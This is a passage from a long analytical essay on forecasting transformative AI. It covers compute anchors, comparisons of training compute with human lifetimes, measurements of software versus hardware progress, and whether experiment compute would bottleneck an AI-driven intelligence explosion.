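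It does have an advantage over the anchors in that researchers could measure some of its inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them for quick, well-calibrated judgments of whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing their speed with that of an ideal judge would give the slowdown. They also suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute it took to match people. They had not done either when they published.

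### Is it really an upper bound?

Imitating people perfectly should be harder than matching their competence, so it should take more compute than the minimum needed to do their work. For example, a Go program can beat every human player while making moves that no human would make. Developers may also find a way to automate research without copying researchers.

Epoch AI tries to turn this bound into an estimate by moving every value closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, so that five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude remains. A bound of 10³⁵ FLOP then becomes an estimate of about 10³² FLOP. The five-sevenths fraction is a judgement, like the guesses that went into the bound. Barnett's own estimate, which assumed 2023 algorithms, was also centred around 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

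The forecaster Nuño Sempere found the approach elegant. His *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) described the approach's output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on several assumptions, above all that the scaling laws continue. He also noticed problems with how the approach models the judge. People who know they update too slowly could correct for it, and a constant slowdown doesn't allow for people sometimes taking evidence as pointing the wrong way.

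His more damaging example is a model whose work is nearly always convincing but occasionally has an obvious flaw, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The scaling law describes average error, which can be low even if the model makes rare mistakes that would ruin a long project. The error also measures how poorly the model predicts *human* text, while a judge reading the model's own writing is looking for things no human would write. A model can predict human text well and still write some of those things.

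Sempere also questioned whether language can be treated as *ergodic*, which roughly means that a long enough sample reveals all its statistical patterns. He suspected that papers containing new discoveries might break this assumption. That would be a serious problem, because transformative AI would have to make discoveries.

The floor, E, is another weak point. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve, so it may include error that this type of model can never remove. If that error were only 0.05, no amount of compute would get the imitation past about 1,900 tokens with a slowdown of 53, and the supposed upper bound would not exist for longer texts.

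In 2024 Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's scaling law from the points on its graph and found that the published curve didn't fit them. According to Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 data points for the precision it stated, but probably had about 400. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into Epoch AI's code, the forecast date for transformative AI moved earlier, which is some reassurance about the bound. But it also found that plausible changes to the slowdown and the text length could delay the median date by decades.

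10³⁵ FLOP is therefore a reasonable guess at the compute imitation would need if the scaling laws hold for eight orders of magnitude beyond today's largest runs, though it isn't a strict upper limit. Developers have also partly moved from imitation to training models on whether their attempts at tasks succeed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, and suggests that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up this later stage of training productively.

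### Training runs measured in human lifetimes

A cruder comparison, without a scaling law, is between completed training runs and Cotra's lifetime figure. Before she raised it, that figure was 10²⁴ FLOP, or a billion seconds of brain activity at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Several runs have used far more. The table doesn't correct for improvements in algorithms, which a later section covers.

| Model | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes |
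|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Epoch AI estimated all the figures except those for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Where developers publish too little, it infers compute from benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Outside observers have guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1,000 lifetimes, based on the chips the company probably had, which would be twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

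If the amount of compute a human brain uses in a lifetime were enough to train human-level AI with existing methods, GPT-4's training compute should have been more than enough. People give different explanations for why GPT-4 fell short of human level.

#### The brain may compute more than the estimate

Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, implies that a lifetime of brain computation takes 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's training used more than the top of that range. For its training to equal one lifetime, the brain would have to do 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. On Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and Grok 4's training would have used a two-thousandth of that. So this explanation works only if Carlsmith's range is too low, which is possible but not what most of the evidence suggests.

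#### The algorithms may be worse than the brain's

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute looks fairly close to a person's in the table, at ten lifetimes, but the model trained on far more text and used far less compute per second of reading. At human reading speed, its 33 trillion training tokens would take about 210,000 years to get through, or some 6,600 times the billion seconds in a lifetime. Training used about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP for each second's worth of text, a seven-hundredth of what the brain is estimated to do in a second.

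Grok 4 is further evidence that total compute is a poor measure of a model's capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet people who assessed it didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

#### The systems may already be close in much of what counts

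A language model's training covers more languages, more law and more chemistry than any one person knows, and some of its training compute went into that breadth. A comparison with humans that counts all of the compute should therefore count the breadth too, and not only what the model does worse. On this view, an estimate based on one lifetime was a fairly good guide, and the remaining gap is small compared with the range of Cotra's anchors. Her adjusted median for the lifetime anchor, 10²⁸ FLOP, is only 20 times what xAI used for Grok 4, but developers haven't yet used enough compute to test that version of the anchor.

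These explanations are compatible. The second has the most direct support, because people learn from so much less material than models do.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words (roughly the number a 13-year-old has heard). DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times as many.

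Model size may account for some of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models reach the same error with less text, and the brain is probably much larger than any current model. But the Chinchilla law implies that size alone wouldn't be enough. Under that law, a model with unlimited parameters that read 100 million words once would still have an error about 2.2 above the floor, ten times Chinchilla's. An ideal judge could usually distinguish its text from a human's within a word or two. This estimate extrapolates far outside the conditions in which DeepMind fitted the law, and it assumes ordinary training methods.

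#### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much researchers can improve those methods. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version, and the organisers test them on grammar and other language skills. In the first year, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. For the skills tested, researchers could therefore close much of the gap by improving the method.

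Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy material first, but this mostly failed. The result is weak evidence against the claim researchers made to Cotra that a well-ordered course of training would let a model learn the basics quickly. However, the models were tiny, and a better ordering might exist.

In the second year, the organisers found a strong relationship between entrants' compute and their average scores. A developer who is short of text can get more out of it by using more compute, so learning from less data doesn't necessarily reduce the training requirement, and may increase it. Ordinary developers have had little reason to economise on text, since collecting another billion words has usually cost them less than getting more from the words they already had.

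None of the challenge's tests resembles the work people do in a job. A model that judges grammar well after training on 100 million words may still have almost no knowledge, and the challenge doesn't show how much text a model needs to reason like an adult.

#### What children get besides words

Children also see and touch things. By Moravec's count, each retina sends the brain about 10 million detections a second. Over 13 years of 12-hour waking days, that adds up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ detections per eye, 60 times the number of tokens DeepSeek used. Most of this must be repetition, because one moment looks much like the next. Blind children learn to speak and reason too, so sight can't be what makes human learning so efficient.

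#### Did evolution do part of the training?

A more serious reply is that evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, whereas developers start training a model from random numbers. If training has to replace both evolution and a child's learning, we should expect it to take more than one lifetime's worth of computation.

But evolution's results had to fit in the genome's 750 megabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about a thousand times that much even at four bits each, so the genome can't contain nearly as much knowledge as a trained model. It could contain a very good learning method, along with useful assumptions about objects, faces and speech. In that case, the reply is largely compatible with the view that our algorithms are worse than the brain's, and it explains how the brain's came to be better.

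A forecast needs to estimate how much compute developers would use to find a comparable method. Repeating evolution would take something like Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Developers search through research instead, and they already use more compute for experiments and other development than for final training runs. The lifetime comparison leaves out both evolution's search and the developers' research.

Some people would instead compare the whole training run to evolution, and what a finished model learns from its prompt to childhood learning. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens, about 750,000 words, which is less than 1% of what a child hears by age 13. On this view, the lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is the wrong benchmark for a training run, and the compute corresponding to evolution could be almost anything up to 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is a fair reason to expect training to take more compute than a human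 lifetime, but it doesn't tell us how much more.

### Two kinds of horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure called the *time horizon*, which is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length (the experience needed to judge a change to a model). An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. If a system succeeds on half the tasks that take skilled people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

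In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses METR's measure to test Cotra's anchors. He reasons that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 were approaching tasks that take a day, so the anchor based on seconds "is ruled out". He doubts that AGI will need a horizon of years, since most projects are shorter or can be split into shorter pieces. He notes that even a chain of employees who each stay less than a year can do valuable work. He warns that METR's figures don't translate perfectly to real life.

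Cotra's effective horizon length describes a training problem, while METR's time horizon describes what a finished system can do. A model trained to predict the next word, with feedback at every step, might then be able to carry out a programming task that takes a person four hours. Its time horizon would be four hours, though its effective horizon length during training might have been a few seconds. Cotra expected something like this to be possible if skills learned on short problems carried over to long ones.

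Long time horizons are, if anything, evidence for Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Nobody has trained a system with enough compute to rule that anchor out. Its median estimate is 10³¹ FLOP, 20,000 times what xAI used to train Grok 4.

Comparing the two measures can still be informative. By Cotra's formula, training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with an effective horizon of one hour would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the total used to train Grok 4. If a developer trained a model of that size with far less compute, and the model can do work that takes people several hours, then either the formula is wrong or most of the training had a much shorter horizon. Either would suggest that human-level AI may take less compute to train than the long-horizon anchor's 10³⁸ FLOP.

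It is unclear how widely this applies. METR's tasks tend to have results that a program can check, and a developer can train on such tasks without waiting long for feedback. It may take years to judge how well someone has run a company or chosen a research programme, and there may be no short exercise that teaches the same skill. Alexander's chain of employees is a reasonable answer where someone can check each person's contribution as it is finished, but it works less well where a project fails even though each contribution looks fine separately.

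## How much of AI's progress came from software and how much from hardware

xAI used about 24 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, but it also had better methods, because researchers had spent two more years improving them. To compare the two runs, we need to know how much compute those improvements were worth.

Researchers measure software progress by choosing a level of performance and comparing the compute used to first reach it with the smallest amount needed some years later. If a result that once took 10²³ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10²² two years later, the gain is fourfold, or twofold a year. This measure includes every improvement other than more FLOP, such as better training data, so "software progress" is a more accurate name than the usual "algorithmic progress".

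### Early measurements

Katja Grace made an early attempt to measure software's contribution in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which mostly covers the years before the deep learning boom and tasks outside machine learning. Cotra didn't examine it in detail, but she reports Christiano's reading of it, that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage.

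In 2020 Hernandez and Brown trained later open-source models until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Outside AI, they reported that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a total speed-up of several hundred thousand times.

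The split between software and hardware depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a bit more compute. Algorithms get nearly all the credit when the target is hard, since an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate for computer vision, which Epoch AI uses in its forecasting model, is faster, at 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, with an 80% range of about 1.8-fold to 6-fold.

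Cotra started from the 16-month figure and lengthened it to two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's, but not on a transformative model that nobody has trained.

### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla law and assumed that each passing year makes a model behave as if it were larger and had read more:

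N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's year, Y₀ is a base year, and g and h are the rates to estimate. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the efficiency gain each year is e^(g + h). In the best fit, the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain each year, which people usually round to three.

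Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute had contributed more than algorithms had. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that compute grew by seven orders of magnitude over this period and that, by Ho and colleagues' estimate, algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold, or a little over four orders of magnitude. On a log scale, algorithms therefore accounted for about 38% of the combined gain.

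The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Ho later called this "clearly false" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Parker Whitfill pointed this out and argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

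Other estimates are close to threefold. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. A study of falling prices for using AI models found about threefold, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists these figures alongside Ho and colleagues' estimate. However, the prices reflect the cost of running models, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

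### A single scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks can't be used to compare models over long periods, because within a year or two new models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they estimate both from 1,324 scores of 179 models. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks let them place easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.

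Capability, C, then grows with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. They get the yearly gain in three steps:

1. They estimate k from families of models that Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes. The average over three Llama families is 0.168.
2. With k fixed, they work out b for each model. Among the most capable models, it rose by 0.297 a year.
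3. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much.

The weak point is k, because those families contain only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain each year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply about a twentyfold gain. Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. The full range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

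### Catching up is easier than leading

The highest recent estimates measure a different quantity, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, covers a dozen thresholds on an index of benchmarks. For each threshold, the author drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average.

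Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with an estimated tenth of the compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week, so much of the drop must reflect how much compute xAI had used. A critic replied that a few such models accounted for the whole result. When MIRI's author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

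The critic still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But the two made similar predictions about how much less compute would be needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later. The author predicted a 20-fold drop and the critic about 13-fold.

Followers can catch up this fast because they can learn from the leader. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and sometimes know how the leader achieved it.

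None of this helps the leader nearly as much. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets others match the resulting model with less compute, but as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't let anyone get a better model out of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of the first human-level AI will have no human-level model to copy. Forecasts of when human-level AI will first be built therefore need the rate of software progress at the frontier, while catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon others could follow.

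The frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on how well old methods would have worked with far more compute, and developers seldom pay for a huge training run with outdated methods. Ho's overall guess, which includes training after the main phase, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He adds that his guess might be different on another day.

If software became ten times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs don't look that different.

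### Gains that appear only at large scale

One explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by swapping parts of a small modern Transformer for older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

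The savings also overlapped. If they had been independent, the modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. Even with other papers' estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover, such as better data, the total stayed below 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. In each case, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute:

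- Transformer: error ∝ C^−0.093
- LSTM: error ∝ C^−0.067

To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 / 0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. The advantage is about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs.

Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the scale of 2023, gives this breakdown of the gain since 2012:

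- replacing LSTMs with early Transformers: 352-fold
- balancing parameters and data as in the Chinchilla results: 3.7-fold
- everything else they include: 2.6-fold

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88% of the total on a log scale, and both depend on the size of the training run. Chinchilla's correction matters more in large runs because developers following the older rule made models too big and trained them on too little text, which wasted more compute as runs grew.

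The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so this extrapolation runs five orders of magnitude past the data. If the difference between the two exponents varies by 25% in either direction, the total ranges from 485 to about 36,000, even when the line must match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. LSTMs might also do better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned Transformers. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more robust than the total, because it holds across this range of exponents.

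#### Why this blurs the line between software and hardware

Even if researchers had invented nothing after the Transformer, algorithms would have seemed to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, as long as developers kept buying more chips. This is because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of increasing size but identical design. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

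We can use the same paper's figures for a rough split of the progress between a 10¹⁶ FLOP run with the methods of 2012 and a 1.3 × 10²² FLOP run with those of 2023:

1. Compute grew by 6.1 orders of magnitude.
2. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the new methods together are worth about 20-fold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude.
3. In a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they are worth 3,360-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. The additional 2.2 orders are available only to a developer who has both the new methods and the larger budget.

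Effective compute grew by 9.6 orders of magnitude. About 63% of that growth came from compute alone, 14% from methods alone, and 23% from the combination of the two. The combination can reasonably be credited to software, which makes software's share 37%, or to hardware, which makes hardware's share 86%.

Even the three-way split doesn't show how the inventions came about. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers wouldn't have made most of them if computation hadn't become cheaper. The next section examines this dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale-dependence as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress aren't a valid guide to future ones. That seems right for forecasts in which compute grows more slowly than it has so far.

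### One year's growth, divided up

Forecasters usually ignore the overlap and multiply two yearly rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports Epoch AI's figures, in which the physical compute for a training run grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 10.7-fold a year (multiplying the rounded rates gives 10.8).

The two rates multiply, so we compare their contributions using logarithms. The natural logarithm of compute's 3.6 is 1.28 and that of software's 3.0 is 1.10, for a total of 2.38. Compute's share is 1.28 / 2.38, or 54%, and software's is 46%.

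The table repeats this calculation for other software rates, keeping physical compute at 3.6-fold. Cotra assumed about 1.3-fold, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct 2.1-fold, the combined benchmark scale gives 6-fold, and Ho guesses 10-fold.

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 83% | 17% |
| 2.1-fold | 7.6-fold | 63% | 37% |
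| 3-fold | 11-fold | 54% | 46% |
| 6-fold | 22-fold | 42% | 58% |
| 10-fold | 36-fold | 36% | 64% |

At sixfold, software is the larger part. Ho's 80% range of 2 to 50 would put software's share between 35% and 75%, so which contributed more is uncertain. Cotra's rate looks too low, since it is below every central estimate for language models given here.

Better chips explain only part of the 3.6-fold annual growth in compute, which came from larger budgets, cheaper computation and longer training runs. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law to mean a 32-fold improvement in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. If computation got cheaper at that pace, falling prices would account for only about 27% of the growth on a log scale. The rest would have come from developers spending more and running their chips for longer.

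### What doesn't fit on either side

#### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and they add examples written by other models. But he thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0. Replacing the design of GPT-2 with that of OLMo-2, an open model, reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both reduced it by a factor of only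 about 15, or 1.57 a year, well below the 44 obtained by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. Multiplying separate gains exaggerates the total, as it does for the parts of a Transformer.

The share due to data may be smaller in large models. Poor text does a lot of harm to a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can train on mediocre text and still benefit from the extra quantity. Patel and Han also think the main value of better designs was to make large training runs possible, since older designs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Small-scale experiments can't measure that benefit.

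Improvements in training data are hard to classify as software or hardware progress. Filtering web pages looks like software progress, because it is a method that others can copy once someone publishes it. But when a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, the usual count of the small model's training compute leaves out what the large model used. Part of the apparent gain from software then comes from that uncounted compute.

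#### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

According to Millidge, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed, became practical partly because models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. The same training would probably have achieved little with GPT-2, so this gain also depends on scale. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and the estimates above only partly capture it.

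Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models, which use extra compute while they answer, gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. A study that counts only training compute attributes this whole gain to software, though part of it comes from the extra compute used for each answer. That part may be growing, since Forethought reports that some models keep improving when given far more compute per task than they used in training.

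The effect may be visible in the overall trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units of capability a year. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, the speedup began some months before the first reasoning model came out, so reasoning can't be the full explanation.

#### GPT-5

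GPT-5 came out about five months after GPT-4.5, and its final training run used less compute. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the combined benchmark scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. With k at 0.168, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed e^(0.56 / 0.168), or about 28, times as much compute to reach GPT-5's score. Since GPT-5's final run used less compute, the formula attributes the entire gain to software. A 28-fold gain in five months is equivalent to well over a thousandfold a year, which isn't believable as a rate of invention.

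GPT-5's score comes from a setting in which it reasons at length, while GPT-4.5 answers directly, so some of the difference comes from the compute used to run the model. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI also had more experience with reinforcement learning and probably better data. GPT-4.5's training compute may also have contributed to its successors. Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, the reasoning model that came between the two, from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, then GPT-4.5's larger training run contributed to GPT-5's performance, which had seemed to show that little compute was necessary.

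## Whether AI research itself is limited by compute

Developers made their past gains in software efficiency while using more and more compute for experiments, so those gains don't show what researchers could have achieved without the extra compute. Suppose human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train with present methods. If researchers can make training a thousand times more efficient using the chips they already have, 10²⁷ FLOP will be enough, which is twice what xAI used for Grok 4. If they need ever larger experiments to do it, a shortage of chips would slow software progress too.

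AI systems now do part of AI research, so a company might soon add the equivalent of thousands of researchers far faster than anyone can build data centres. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI would find better algorithms that produce better AI, and progress would accelerate without new hardware. Whether this can happen depends largely on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

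### Labour and compute as inputs to research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics to describe how the two inputs combine:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is the compute for experiments, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and γ is the weight of compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below one, compute caps research effort, however much labour a company adds.

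For a simple example, set K and L to 1 today, give them equal weight, and then raise labour 100-fold while compute stays the same:

- With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. Research effort barely doubles.
- With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
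| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | No ceiling |

The speed of progress also depends on whether new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as θ × A^φ × F^λ. A is the current quality of the algorithms, F is research effort, φ describes how past progress affects further progress, λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a constant. Once AI can do the researchers' job, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labor, L, grows along with A.

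In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity σ is above one, progress then accelerates without limit as long as φ + λ is greater than one, which earlier studies found possible. If σ is below one, F stops at its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than one. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

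### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to salaries. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024.

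Two versions of the model gave opposite results. Measuring research compute in FLOP gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. Measuring it in *frontier experiments* gave an elasticity of −0.10. Frontier experiments are the number of training runs of the largest current size that a company could do with its research compute. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

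The two versions differ because a FLOP became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. Compute per employee rose steeply as the price of compute fell, which looks like companies replacing people with cheap compute. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the cost of one experiment at that size rose faster than salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't get the same results by hiring more researchers.

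Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI interprets the same spending figures differently. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, but it had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion. It counted all $5 billion as research and development because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training of released models, so on this reading OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for other research and development as on final training runs.

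If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity wouldn't change, but a ratio that drifted over time would distort both versions, especially the second. By fixing the ratio, Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated another way. The paper describes these checks as giving similar results, but 0.89 is below one, while the other two values are above it. Even so, with equal weights, a value of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 300 times today's research effort, too high to matter for some time.

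Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to doubt the first version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later wrote with Cunningham and others, calls their findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves limits on experimental and training compute out of its model.

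### The case for a tight limit

The basic argument that compute limits AI research is that machine learning is empirical, so researchers can't tell which ideas will work without trying them. A million AI researchers could waste less compute by planning experiments better, but once they had removed the waste, they would need more chips to learn more. Each new idea would also take more experiments to find than the last, so progress would slow. Tom Davidson sets out this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), although he mostly disagrees with it.

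Company spending gives some support to the view that compute limits AI research. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work other than final training runs, and the company probably would not have bought so much if it could have learned the same things by hiring. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because it can copy what works. Of the two such companies in their sample, only MiniMax clearly fitted this pattern, so they consider the evidence inconclusive.

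Spending shares can also give a rough idea of how much extra labour would help. If a company divides its budget well, adding 1% more of an input raises research effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With an elasticity of substitution of one, 100 times the labour would then raise research effort by a factor of 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, instead of the tenfold in the table. But the shares describe only small changes from the present mix, so they can't show whether research effort has a ceiling or how low it would be.

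The need to test ideas at large scale may be a more serious constraint. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that most improve large models take the most compute to find and validate. If so, researchers restricted to small experiments would miss the most useful algorithms.

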